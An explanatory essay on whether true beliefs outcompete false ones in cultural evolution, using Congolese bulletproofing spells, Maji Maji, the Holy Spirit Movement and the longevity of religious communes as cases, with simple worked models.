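# False religious beliefs and the assumption that true beliefs win out

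## The assumption that true beliefs win out, and what cultural evolution selects for

Religions are the standard counterexample to the common view that true beliefs displace false ones over time. Their doctrines contradict one another, so many must be false, yet religion has reached virtually every known human society, and some religions appear to have helped the communities that practised them. Researchers in cultural evolution study how a population's beliefs and practices change as people copy and keep some variants more than others. They explain a belief's spread by what makes people adopt it and pass it on, and truth is only one influence on that. How strong an influence it is remains an open question for religion and for the newer case of beliefs that people take from AI systems.

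### Three versions of the assumption

The assumption can concern individuals, public debate or whole groups, and evidence against it in one form may leave the others untouched.

In its individual form, the assumption holds that a person who meets two rival claims tends to accept the better-supported one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) gives the example of a community of scientists in which one hypothesis starts with a researcher or two and spreads until most of the field holds it, while another is soon abandoned. The difference may lie in predictive power, simplicity or fit with existing theory. One can describe this as hypotheses spreading or as scientists choosing between them, and the second description is the individual form of the assumption. Scientists are the easiest case for it, though, because they have training, instruments and colleagues who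 gain by catching their mistakes. The example doesn't show how a farmer decides between two explanations of why the rain failed.

The public version of the assumption is that open debate sorts true beliefs from false ones, which might work even where many of the debaters reason badly. Its most famous statement is in *Areopagitica*, the poet John Milton's 1644 appeal to the English Parliament. Parliament had passed a law to license the press the year before, as Solomon recounts in *History Speaks*. Milton wanted truth and falsehood to compete openly, and asked "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" But he excluded Catholicism and "open superstition" from toleration, and recommended the fire and the executioner for books that proved mischievous after publication. He also conceded that truth, when people first see it through prejudice and custom, looks less plausible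 than many errors. This is a large concession, because a true claim that looks implausible at first can win only if someone keeps listening to it.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. gave the idea its American form in 1919, when he dissented from a Supreme Court ruling that upheld twenty-year sentences for Russian immigrants who had circulated leaflets against sending American troops to Russia. In the dissent, excerpted on the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States* page, Holmes argued that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Milton had predicted that truth would win, whereas Holmes proposed competition as a test of truth and called the constitutional theory behind it an experiment. Competition may be the best test available and still be a poor one. On religion it has been slow to produce a result, since several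 incompatible creeds have each kept enormous followings for more than a thousand years.

John Stuart Mill firmly defended free discussion, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he dismissed the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution as one of the "pleasant falsehoods which men repeat after one another". He was answering Samuel Johnson's claim that persecution is an ordeal truth always survives. By Mill's count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. After Luther, persistent persecution rooted Protestantism out of Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire. He thought Christianity had spread in the Roman Empire because the persecutions were short, with long quiet intervals between them.

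These cases count against truth under persecution but leave open how it fares in a free debate. But Mill added that people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough social pressure will generally stop the spread of either, even without any law. The one real advantage he allowed truth was that later generations tend to rediscover a true opinion, even after several suppressions, until it reappears at a time when nobody is strong enough to crush it. This advantage lies in how often an idea turns up, and it depends on there being evidence for people to find. People can rediscover that a plant lowers fever by observing its effects, but it is much less clear how they could rediscover by observation which of two accounts of the afterlife is right.

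The group version holds that groups with accurate beliefs outlast or outgrow groups without them. McEntire's *Dysmemic Pressure* (2024) starts from a similar premise, that an organisation can avoid disasters and adapt if it receives accurate reports of risk. But he argues that such reports often fail to arrive because they hurt the person who files them, even though they help the organisation. In his account, middle managers at the phone maker Nokia knew for years that its Symbian software was failing but sent optimistic reports anyway. So an accurate belief can be good for a group and still fail to spread within it. McEntire chose three well-known failures, so his cases show that this happens but not how often. The consequences of error also varied. Nokia's phone business collapsed, while NASA, which lost the space shuttle Challenger, and the bank Wells Fargo, which had a scandal over fraudulent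 accounts, still exist.

### How cultural evolution works

In the study of cultural evolution, culture means whatever people learn from one another, including beliefs, skills, norms, languages and rules. It evolves in the sense that it varies, people transmit it, and some variants do better than others. Variation arises because people misremember what they heard, improve on it or make up something new. People can pass on culture by more routes than they can pass on genes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes learning from parents, from other members of the older generation and from peers, and notes that change is faster when peers learn from each other. *A Computational Model for Measuring Adaptability Among U.S. Farmers* (2026) defines selection as any situation in which people are more likely to acquire and pass on one trait than an alternative, a definition that doesn't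 require beliefs to be true.

People rarely copy others at random. Researchers call the regular patterns in whom and what people copy "transmission biases", using "bias" in the statistical sense, which implies no fault. Three of these biases come up often.

A content bias is a tendency to favour an idea because of its content. For instance, people remember and repeat stories that stir emotion or concern social relationships. People can also favour an idea because they see that it is useful, which is one way truth might help an idea spread.

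Prestige bias is a preference for copying people whom others already copy. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, distinguish it from success bias, which is copying people who do well, and treat prestige as a convenient proxy for success. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* credits Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson with the argument for such a shortcut, which is that people often cannot tell which behaviours lead to success. A young hunter who imitates the best hunter in the village may pick up both a good way of tracking and a useless charm. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, tested prestige against content by presenting a creation story in a high-prestige or a low-prestige regional accent. The story contained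 social, survival, emotional, moral, rational and counterintuitive material, and they found that the prestige of the accent had a significant effect.

Conformity is a more than proportional tendency to adopt whatever is common. If 60 of 100 neighbours hold a belief, someone who copies a neighbour at random has a 60% chance of acquiring it, and a conformist has a higher chance. Joseph Henrich and Boyd showed in a 1998 model that conformity can keep a population's common beliefs stable even when individuals copy badly. It stabilises false beliefs as well as it does true ones. *When Good News Fails in Evolution* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis by Vidiella and colleagues in which strong conformity impedes the spread of beneficial innovations. Even without conformity, a rare idea is at a disadvantage because people can't adopt an idea they have never encountered. Researchers dispute how much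 conformity explains. Manning, Thompson and Morgan say researchers previously thought it was central to the survival of arbitrary traditions, and they point to recent theory that gives cognitive biases a role.

Ideas are only partly like genes. Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976 that ideas, or "memes", replicate as genes do, but few researchers now accept this as a general account. A believer in God may have acquired the belief from two parents, one evangelist or a whole town, with no single original to trace. People also rebuild ideas from fragments, often in similar forms because human minds are alike in many ways. Dan Sperber calls the stable outcomes attractors. Some have practical causes. When an engineering problem has only a few good solutions that are easy to find, people keep arriving at them. This is the kind of rediscovery that Mill considered truth's one advantage. But other attractors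 come from shared habits of thought, which can make people reinvent an error as reliably as a truth, so false beliefs may have the same advantage.

This possibility is central to what many researchers think about religion. On the by-product account, religious ideas spread because they fit ordinary human cognition, and they need not benefit anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Approaches to Religion* surveys the relevant habits of thought. People readily detect agents, a tendency that helped their ancestors avoid predators. Mistaking wind in the grass for a leopard wastes only a moment, while mistaking a leopard for wind can be fatal, so a bias towards false alarms can help an animal survive. The same tendency may lead people to see spirits behind storms. People also attribute thoughts to others, and find it hard to stop when a relative dies. They look for purposes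 in nature and in misfortune. And they may remember ideas that break just a few expectations, such as a weeping statue, better than either ordinary ideas or very bizarre ones.

Critics have challenged several of these proposals, including the special device for detecting agents. Another objection, the "Mickey Mouse problem", is that a talking mouse also breaks a few expectations, yet nobody worships him. Cognitive fit may explain why gods are easy to imagine but not why people commit to one god in particular and ignore the rest.

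Rival explanations start from benefits to the group. Cultural group selection is the spread of a belief or practice because groups that have it survive, grow or attract more imitators than groups that lack it. A group advantage is any gain in survival, size or cooperation that a group gets from a shared belief, even if the belief harms individual members. Biologists mostly reject selection between groups as an explanation of cooperation in animals, partly because migrants carry their genes with them, which reduces the differences between groups. Bravo (2010), in *Cultural commons and cultural evolution*, explains that this objection is weaker for culture because human migrants often take up the customs of the group they join. Conflict between groups also strengthens selection between them.

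The rules of Bravo's own simulation favor the group version of the assumption. He represented the environment as a string of 150 random binary digits and gave each of 256 agents a string of six digits. An agent earned a point for every place where its string matched the environment, and low scorers copied high scorers. With one undivided population, a single string took over. When he divided the agents into groups, let them copy only within their group and let low scorers defect to more successful groups, different strings survived together because they exploited different parts of the environment. If a matching string stands for an accurate belief, accurate beliefs spread in the simulation because Bravo's rules reward accuracy. It still has to be shown that accuracy is rewarded in real groups, where a false belief could also make a group successful if it led people to cooperate.

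According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is still unsettled whether cultural group selection explains much of human cooperation. Many scholars of religion now combine the two approaches, neither of which requires religious beliefs to be true. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan, for example, began with the by-product account and came to think that it "cannot do the job alone".

### A worked example

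Some illustrative arithmetic shows how little truth need matter. Suppose that 1% of a population holds a false belief and 99% holds its true rival. In each period, every 100 holders of the false belief give rise to 110 holders in the next, and every 100 holders of the true belief give rise to 105. The copying rates are 1.10 and 1.05. Both beliefs gain adherents as the population grows, but the ratio of false to true believers, which starts at 1 to 99, rises each period by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. The two sides are equal when that factor has compounded to 99:

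t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99 periods

| Period | Share holding the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 3% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 75 | 25% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 150 | 92% |
| 198 | 99% |

An observer would see a small sect for the first 50 periods. The numbers are invented, and real rates would not stay fixed. Under strong conformity, for instance, a belief held by 1% of people might never spread.

Truth affects the result only through the copying rates. Suppose evidence brings the true belief some extra converts and raises its rate from 1.05 to 1.08. It still loses, though the false belief needs about 250 periods to reach half the population. At 1.12, the true belief would persist and the false one would dwindle. The false belief might also harm its believers. If acting on it removed one believer in twenty each period, its rate would fall from 1.10 to about 1.045, just under the true belief's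 original 1.05, and it would slowly disappear. The truth advantage, meaning the extent to which a true claim wins more acceptance than a false one under the same conditions, should therefore be measured case by case, since it can be real and still too small to decide the outcome. McEntire makes the general point that an idea's truth and its capacity to spread are separate variables, and that all four combinations occur.

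### What "false" means here

Calling a religious belief false is a claim about the world, and there are two ways to support that claim without settling any theological questions.

One reason to think false religious beliefs can spread widely is that religions contradict each other. Christians teach that Jesus died on the cross, and the prevailing Muslim reading of the Qur'an is that he did not. At least one of these doctrines is false, and each belongs to a tradition with more than a billion followers, so a false doctrine has spread on that scale. More generally, if ten doctrines exclude one another, at least nine are false. This argument doesn't show which one is true, if any is. It also applies only where doctrines conflict, and religions share many claims, including ordinary historical ones.

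Testing can also expose false religious beliefs, because some of them predict events that anyone can observe. For example, some fighters in eastern Congo believe that a ritual protects against bullets, and others can see if it fails. But such a failure would not refute the existence of the spirits credited with the protection, let alone the rest of the religion.

Neither argument shows that every religious claim is false. Explaining why people believe something also doesn't show whether it is true, since a mind quick to detect agents would produce belief in gods whether or not any existed. Some philosophers instead infer a belief's truth from its success, but that inference assumes that being true gives a belief a sizeable advantage in spreading, which is what is in doubt.

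### Four questions to ask of any case

Authors give different lists of what makes beliefs spread. *Cultural Evolutionary Psychology of Belief* (2022) groups the influences into the content of a belief, its fit with a person's conditions, the social dynamics around it, and the wider social and ecological setting. Nichols and Purzycki (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, report concern among researchers that the field has grown faster than its theory, so any such list is best taken as a guide to what to look for. The most important questions for the assumption that true beliefs win out are how much feedback believers get, how much an error harms them, what the group gains, and how appealing the belief is to pass on.

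Feedback is information from the world that soon and clearly shows a believer whether a belief was right. Someone who thinks a bridge is open gets feedback on reaching it, while someone who thinks an offering will please an ancestor may never get any. McEntire argues that falsehoods last longer in organisations where consequences come late or are hard to trace to a cause, and contrasts trading desks and emergency services with strategic planning. Even when people could test a claim, they may find it too expensive or dangerous to try.

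How much a false belief harms the people who hold it is separate from how much feedback they get about it. A mistaken view of how the world began may do almost no harm, while belief in a useless remedy can be ruinous if people take it in place of one that works. Serious harm can reduce the number of believers even if none of them ever changes their mind, as in the arithmetic above. An error that does little harm can persist among people who are sensible about everything else.

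If a shared belief makes a village safer, the sceptics there are safer too, so the proportion of believers need not change. This benefit spreads the belief only if villages with more believers grow faster, last longer or draw more imitators than villages with fewer. An explanation of a religion's spread by its benefits to society is therefore incomplete without evidence that groups differed in their beliefs and that the difference affected which groups flourished.

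Appeal covers the biases described earlier, and also a belief's effect on the person who passes it on, which researchers have studied less. Most models concern the receiver, who prefers what is common, moving or useful. *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution* focuses on the sender. Whether or not its teachings are true, a doctrine that obliges its followers to preach, or to raise their children in the faith, will reach more people than one that lets them keep quiet.

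## Bulletproofing rituals in eastern Congo

Spells that are supposed to protect people from bullets are widespread among the armed groups of the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Belief in them ought to be hard to keep, because a gunfight gives quick feedback and a believer who is wrong may die. In *Why Being Wrong Can Be Right* (2017), the economists Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra argue that the belief lasts because villages that share it defend themselves better. The evidence is much better for some steps of their argument than for others.

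### The elder's dream and the goat

Eastern Congo has seen almost continuous conflict since 1994, when Hutu militias fled there after the Rwandan genocide. Until 2012 the FDLR, a Hutu armed group, regularly raided Bulambika, a village in South Kivu province. Its fighters hid in the forest and hills and came out to pillage, rape and kill, so villagers could not safely work their more distant fields. In January 2012 they killed 13 people in one neighbouring village, and in May they killed 32 in another. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra reconstructed what happened next from interviews and focus groups in South Kivu in March 2015.

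One evening in 2012, an elder of the village dreamed that his ancestors taught him how to make bullets miss the young men or bounce off them. He was already known for such dreams. He travelled to a distant forest for the roots, plants and animal organs his ancestors had specified, made a powder from them and gave it to a goat. Then he asked other villagers to shoot the goat. It survived, and they took this as proof that the spell, or gri-gri, worked.

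This was a weak experiment. It used one goat, with no untreated goat for comparison, and Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra don't report how many people fired or from how far away. But the elder held a public trial that could have gone against him, so the villagers were not indifferent to evidence.

He then performed the ritual on volunteers, mostly young men, whose protection lasted for hours or days. When the FDLR came, the volunteers stayed and fought where they would once have fled, and they followed the raiders deep into the forest. They began with machetes and took guns from the enemies they killed. The spell spread quickly through the surrounding area of Bunyakiri and became one of several versions used by the Raia Mutomboki ("angry population" in Swahili), a self-defence militia with members from many villages. By March 2015 the FDLR had gone, and the villagers had lived in peace for two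 years.

### Why deaths did not refute the spell

When some of the protected men died, their neighbours concluded that the dead men had broken one of the spell's conditions. According to Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra's summary of their research, the conditions at Bulambika included bans on drinking rainwater, eating zucchini and having sex with a woman during her period. Other groups forbade looking backwards in battle, stealing or rape. Nobody can easily check whether a dead man drank rainwater the night before. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra add in the working-paper version that the conditions are often ambiguous, so a fighter might have partly broken one.

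Some invented numbers show how much protection this excuse gives the belief. Suppose that an unprotected fighter has a 5% chance of dying in a battle, and that villagers think half of all fighters break a condition. If the spell works, 2.5% of fighters should die, and if it is useless, 5% should. A death is therefore twice as likely if the spell is useless, and it halves the odds that the spell works. Each survival raises those odds slightly, by a factor of 0.975/0.95. After a battle in which one man in 20 dies, the odds have changed by a factor of

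½ × (0.975/0.95)¹⁹ ≈ 0.82

Someone who began at 19 to 1 in favour of the spell would need about 15 such battles to reach even odds, so the conditions slow learning but don't stop it. But if villagers hear about every survivor and only half of the deaths, they will hear of 38 survivals and one death from two battles, and the odds in favour of the spell will rise by about a third. *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) likewise found that underreporting of failures can lead people to overrate divination.

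Experience changed which spells people used, but not their belief that the ancestors could supply better ones. Congolese fighters once used a charm called the *arrête-canon*, which was supposed to let them keep bullets from leaving a traditional gun by moving their hands. Machine guns fired too fast for it, so specialists developed the *anti-balle*, which is supposed to work against bullets of any speed. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra counted 46 military spells in the two Kivu provinces, including some for invisibility and for stopping helicopters in the air.

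The conditions can discourage abuse as well as excuse failure. A fighter who thinks he will lose his protection if he steals from civilians has a reason not to steal even when nobody is watching. *Armed groups, IHL and the invisible world* (2021) makes the broader point that spiritual beliefs may influence how far armed groups respect the laws of war. However, Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra report that militias relaxed their conditions against abusing civilians as their ties to the population weakened, so the rules restrained fighters only while the group had some interest in restraint.

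### How a false belief could help a village

Economists call a village's safety from raiders a public good because people who hid while others fought enjoy it too. Each fighter bears his own risk but receives only a small part of the total benefit, so villagers acting in their own interest fight less than would be best for the village. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra also assume that a man fights more effectively with others beside him. In their model, a belief in bulletproofing makes fighting seem less dangerous, which brings villagers' effort closer to the level that is best for the village.

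The main result doesn't depend on reinforcement, and a simpler version without it is easier to follow. Let each of N villagers choose an effort e, and let villager i receive

payoff = B × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) − c × eᵢ²/2

Here B is what each villager gains from one unit of anybody's effort, and c sets how costly effort is. A villager who considers only his own payoff adds effort until another unit would cost him as much as he gains from it, at e = B/c. But that unit benefits all N villagers, so the best effort for the group is NB/c. If a spell convinces villagers that fighting is exactly N times less costly than it is, each chooses B/(c/N) = NB/c, the best effort for the group.

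With ten villagers and B = c = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Perceived cost as a share of true cost | Effort by each villager | True payoff to each villager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (accurate belief) | 1 | 9.5 |
| 1/5 | 5 | 37.5 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 50 |
| 1/19 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 1/25 | 25 | −62.5 |

Villagers who underestimate the cost of fighting more than nineteenfold do worse than they would with no false belief. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra note that the belief helps only if it isn't too extreme, but their numerical example can't show the harm from an extreme belief because it caps effort at 1, the efficient level. In the example, two fighters' joint output is the square root of the product of their efforts. With accurate beliefs, each exerts an effort of 1/2 and gets a payoff of 3/8. If both think that fighting costs half of what it does, each exerts 1 and gets 1/2. Without the cap, fighters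 who put the cost at less than a third of its true value would do worse than fighters with accurate beliefs.

The model also raises a problem for how the belief could spread. If nine people in the ten-person village above are believers and one is a sceptic, each believer exerts an effort of 10 and receives 41, while the sceptic exerts 1 and receives 90.5. A sceptic always gets 49.5 more than a believer in the same village, so the belief would die out if people copied their most successful neighbours. A lone believer among nine sceptics gets −31. Believers do better than the members of a wholly sceptical village only when at least six of the ten believe. A public ritual that convinces most of the young men at once could pass that threshold, whereas one-by-one conversion would have trouble getting started.

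### Competition between villages

The belief therefore needs strong selection between villages to offset its disadvantage within them. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra expect such selection in eastern Congo because the villages are small and homogeneous, few men move between them, and militias usually stop their members from leaving. Armed groups also fight often, partly over a limited tax base. They called selection between groups "very strong" in the working paper and "likely" in the corresponding sentence of the published article, but did not measure it in either version.

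Later research by Sanchez de la Sierra and others makes it doubtful that the belief spread through the destruction of sceptical villages. In *Social Origins of Militias*, Marchais, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the history of 239 villages in North and South Kivu and found that villages there rarely disappear. Imitation is more plausible, and Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra allow for it, since people might compare themselves with the members of a safer village and adopt its beliefs. The spell's quick spread around Bunyakiri fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which frightened people adopt anything that promises safety before they know the results.

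A comparison of armed groups gives the selection argument little support. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra had information on the magic of 53 active groups, of which 46 used gri-gri. The other seven all had Rwandan origins or affinities, so a group's cultural background seems to predict its use of spells. One of the seven, the FDLR, preyed on villages for years without such charms. Another, M23, later seized so much territory that the Congolese army and many smaller armed groups joined forces against it, according to IPIS, a Belgian research institute. M23 has had support from Rwanda, so its victories are weak evidence about the value of charms. But a belief that nearly all the local militias share cannot explain why some of them did better than others.

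What helps one group may also harm its neighbours. Rift Valley Institute's *DRC* describes fighting around Bunyakiri that involved the Raia Mutomboki and two other militias. During the fighting, members of two armed groups burned down villages. If a spell makes fighters on both sides bolder, it may leave each village better defended but make the whole area more dangerous.

Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, found that helpful false beliefs can evolve without competition between separate groups. In their simulation of 500 agents, each linked to three neighbours, agents inherited beliefs about the costs and benefits of cooperating and acted on them, while the real payoffs determined which agents reproduced. When the benefit of cooperating was about 4.3 times the cost, most agents evolved false beliefs that made cooperation seem sensible. When it was about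 2.1 times the cost, most evolved roughly accurate beliefs. Whether this supports the Congolese case depends on the ratio of benefit to cost there, which nobody has estimated. Attacking men with machine guns is extremely dangerous, but ending massacres is also a large benefit.

### Other reasons to fight

Even if the villagers' new willingness to fight saved Bulambika, the spell may not have made them willing. Marchais and colleagues studied the growth of the Raia Mutomboki after 2011, when the Congolese army moved its troops out of Shabunda district to reorganise them and the FDLR took advantage of their absence. The militia grew only in the villages where the withdrawal had made people less safe. More than 57% of the extra participation in those villages came from people who wanted to protect their community. Social status and pressure from neighbours accounted for part of the rest. Growth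 was also concentrated where village leaders held public recruitment campaigns.

Members of the militia mentioned protective amulets in interviews, but Marchais and colleagues did not compare villages with and without them. Men who had already decided to fight might have sought a charm for reassurance. Communities can also overcome the temptation to let others do the fighting by shaming those who stay at home, which requires no false belief about bullets. And the FDLR was under attack from the Congolese and Rwandan armies in these years, so its retreat may not have been due to the villagers alone.

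The ritual might also help for reasons unrelated to what fighters believe about bullets. According to an account of interviews with 21 former Congolese soldiers (Wits University, 2024), their rituals gave them confidence and strengthened team unity, discipline and loyalty to their commanders. Men who have gone through a secret ceremony together may stand their ground because they trust one another. To separate the effect of belief from the effect of the shared ceremony, researchers would have to compare believers and doubters who underwent the same ritual.

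Nunn, Sanchez de la Sierra and three co-authors later ran an experiment with beer sellers in North Kivu. For *On the Importance of African Traditional Religion for Economic Behavior* (Butinda, Lameke et al., 2024), they paid for 44 sellers to attend a ritual against theft in the summer of 2017. They randomised the order of attendance so they could compare sellers who had attended with those still waiting. Before the ritual, thieves struck on about 2% of days, but sellers felt certain on about 9% of days that a theft would happen the next day. After it, the rate of theft did not change, but sellers who believed in such rituals worried less about theft, bought more stock, ran out less often and made higher profits. Sceptics who attended showed none of these effects.

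Belief was not randomly assigned, and there were only 30 believers and 14 sceptics. Still, this is good evidence that faith in a protective ritual can change what people do when their own money is at stake. It supports the first step of the bulletproofing argument, in which the spell changes how much risk people accept. It doesn't support the later steps, because the sellers' situation differed from the fighters'. The sellers had overestimated the danger, so a presumably false belief about an amulet made their estimate of the risk of theft more accurate, whereas bulletproofing makes a fighter's estimate of the danger less accurate. Sellers also kept their own profits, so the belief could spread among them without competition between groups. Even so, Butinda and colleagues estimate that only nine sellers gained more over three months than the ritual would have cost them.

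The other weakness in the Bulambika story is that the village won. Researchers who visit a village at peace hear from survivors, and a village that performed the same ritual and lost may have scattered or may not want to talk about it. Marchais and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by asking local experts how many villagers had ever joined each armed group, so that the count would include men who had since died. Nobody has made a comparable count of villages that relied on bulletproofing and lost.

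### Maji Maji and the Holy Spirit Movement

Some losses were too large to go unrecorded. In July 1905 people in the south of German East Africa, now Tanzania, rose against a colonial government that had forced them to grow cotton. A spirit medium, Kinjikitile Ngwale, gave out a medicine made with water, *maji* in Swahili, that was supposed to turn German bullets into water. It helped unite about twenty peoples who had no common government, the kind of collective effort that Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra's model predicts. In August thousands of fighters attacked the German post at Mahenge, and machine-gun fire killed many of them. According to a much-repeated account, Ngoni fighters who fled a German attack that October threw away their bottles of medicine, shouting that the maji was a lie. German forces destroyed villages and crops to end the rebellion. Estimates of African deaths, most of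 them from famine, range from 75,000 to 300,000.

Alice Auma raised the Holy Spirit Movement in northern Uganda in 1986. Her followers called her Lakwena, after a spirit she said possessed her. Her soldiers smeared themselves with shea oil for protection against bullets, and she forbade them to take cover. They won some early battles and advanced to the area around Jinja, about 80 kilometres from the capital, where government troops routed them in late 1987.

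The simple model above can account for these defeats with one change. In the table, belief reduced the perceived cost of fighting by a fixed proportion, so people would still fight less against a deadlier enemy. But a spell believed to stop any bullet may keep the perceived cost equally low however dangerous the enemy is, so the same belief could save a village from raiders but destroy it when it faces an army. Suppose the ten villagers always perceive a cost of 0.1, and the true cost rises from 1 to 4. Each still exerts an effort of 10, but their payoff falls from 50 to −100. Villagers with accurate beliefs would cut their effort to 0.25 and receive about 2.4 each.

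Other movements with similar beliefs had more success. *Militias in Civil Wars* describes Naparama, a volunteer militia in northern Mozambique. The traditional healer Manuel António founded it in the late 1980s to fight the Renamo rebels. His medicine was also meant to stop bullets, and his followers won back territory from Renamo. A few famous victories and defeats are not enough to tell whether the belief helps groups on average.

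Defeat did not necessarily end such ideas. Grey Dynamics' *Black Magic* notes that the Lord's Resistance Army, led by Joseph Kony, can be seen as a successor of the Holy Spirit Movement. Many civilians in northern Uganda found it believable that Kony was possessed by several spirits, because people there already considered possession common. A lost war can destroy a movement and discredit its prophet without changing the wider beliefs that made the prophet credible, and another leader can then draw on those beliefs.

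## Religious and secular communes in nineteenth-century America

In nineteenth-century America, many groups founded communes, settlements whose members shared work and property. Some were religious and others followed secular reformers, and the religious ones lasted much longer. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a count of 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious communes, 63% survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. If the risk was the same every year, about 4.5% of religious communes and 16% of secular ones dissolved annually.

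The religious communes disagreed with one another about doctrine, so some that lasted must have held false beliefs. Their strict rules may have helped them last by keeping out people who would have lived off the work of others.

### How strict rules keep out free riders

A commune that shares everything equally feeds idle members as well as hard-working ones. This attracts free riders, who take the benefits without contributing, and if there are too many of them, the workers stop working or leave. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1992 that religious groups deter free riders by demanding sacrifices that seem pointless to outsiders. Anthropologists call these sacrifices costly signals, meaning acts that show commitment because they would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked it.

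A painful initiation is a simple example. The biologist David Sloan Wilson points out in *My Spiritual Journey Part 5* that nobody would endure one without intending to stay for a long time. Suppose that living in a commune brings a benefit of 10 a year, and that doing a fair share of the work reduces it by 4. A worker gains 6 a year and an idler gains 10. If the initiation is as bad as losing 20, a worker who stays four years still comes out ahead, while someone who wants a year of free board ends up 10 worse off. But the initiation doesn't deter an idler who plans to stay for a decade.

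Rules that members must keep every year can deter him, provided that only committed members get something out of keeping them. Suppose that believers expect a reward in the next life and value it at 10 for each year of obedience. If the rules cost 12 a year, an idler without the belief loses 2 and leaves, whereas a believer who works comes out 4 ahead and stays. More generally, let B be the yearly value of commune life, w the cost of the work, r the cost of the rules and s the reward that believers expect. The idler leaves and the working believer stays when

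B < r < B + s − w

With the numbers above, any rules that impose a burden between 10 and 16 will drive out the idler but keep the worker. If s is smaller than w, no rules can do this, because any strict enough to drive out the idler would drive out the worker too.

If the heavenly reward is imaginary, the believer in this example loses 6 a year. Real communes can be less harsh because members can also watch one another and expel idlers. An idler who shares the belief is a more serious problem, because he has a net gain of 8 and stays. Strict rules screen out unbelievers, so they help ensure that the work gets done only if believers also tend to be willing workers, perhaps because they fear divine punishment for idleness.

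The expected reward matters because religious signals are otherwise easy to fake, since nothing physically prevents a free rider from fasting or praying. Richard Sosis, an anthropologist, suggested in *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?* (2003) that committed members find the rules less burdensome than outsiders do, partly because many have kept them since childhood. Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, report mixed evidence for this and propose that the difference lies in the benefits people expect. They asked 369 Mauritians to imagine either a hard hike with a heavy backpack or the Kavadi, a Hindu ritual that involves piercing the skin. Tamil Hindus, whose community performs the ritual, expected a lower physical burden than Christians did, but higher material costs and consistently more supernatural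 benefits. This supports the idea that belief makes the burden worthwhile, though Christians are an imperfect stand-in for half-hearted Tamils, who would be better placed to exploit the group.

### What Sosis and Bressler found

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 of them religious. They searched historical documents and monographs for the demands each commune made of its members, such as bans on alcohol or tobacco, dress rules, and the surrender of belongings. They compared the number of demands with how long the commune survived.

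A secular commune was about three times as likely as a religious one to dissolve in any given year. Religious communes with more requirements for members lasted longer, but the number of requirements made no clear difference among secular communes.

The results match the theory only for religious communes. Wilson notes that the theory "says nothing about religion per se", so secular communes with demanding rules should also have outlived those with lax ones. Either the burden of the rules did not keep communes together, or it did so only in combination with something that only religious communes had.

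The number of requirements is also a rough measure of how much a commune demanded of its members. For most people, celibacy is a much greater sacrifice than giving up jewellery, and the same rule can be much harder on one member than another. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research sheds light on how social hierarchies influence extreme collective rituals*, richer devotees in Mauritius tend to spend money on the Kavadi, while poorer ones tend to undergo piercings. Historical records may also distort the count, because a commune that lasted fifty years had more time to add rules and write them down than one that lasted two.

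### Whether people who pay the cost cooperate more

The theory assumes that people who follow demanding religious rules are also more willing to cooperate. Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, tested this in Israel's kibbutzim, communes whose members traditionally receive equal incomes whatever their job. They visited 18 kibbutzim and matched seven religious ones with secular ones of similar size, age, wealth and degree of privatisation. In all, 558 members took part.

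Each member played a game at home with an anonymous member of the same kibbutz. The two shared an envelope containing 100 shekels, then worth about $25, and each decided privately how much to take. If their claims came to more than 100, neither got anything. Otherwise they kept what they had claimed, and the researchers increased the remainder by half and split it equally between them. Each shekel a player left in the envelope therefore cost that player 0.25 shekels but earned the pair an extra 0.5.

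Orthodox Judaism requires men, but not women, to pray together three times a day. On the religious kibbutzim, men who attended synagogue daily took 27.2 shekels on average, compared with 33.1 for men who went less often and 33.7 for women. On the secular kibbutzim, men took 30.1 and women 30.5, so sex alone doesn't explain why observant men took less. But religious members as a whole took about 32 shekels on average, slightly more than secular members. Ruffle and Sosis find religious members more cooperative overall only after statistical adjustments, and the difference is no longer significant once they control for what players expected their partners to take.

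The study is therefore better evidence about individuals than about religious groups. Ruffle and Sosis acknowledge that they cannot tell whether daily prayer made men more cooperative or cooperative men were more willing to pray daily. They note that the ritual would be useful for screening in either case, since it would be a reliable sign of a good partner even if it did not change anyone's behavior.

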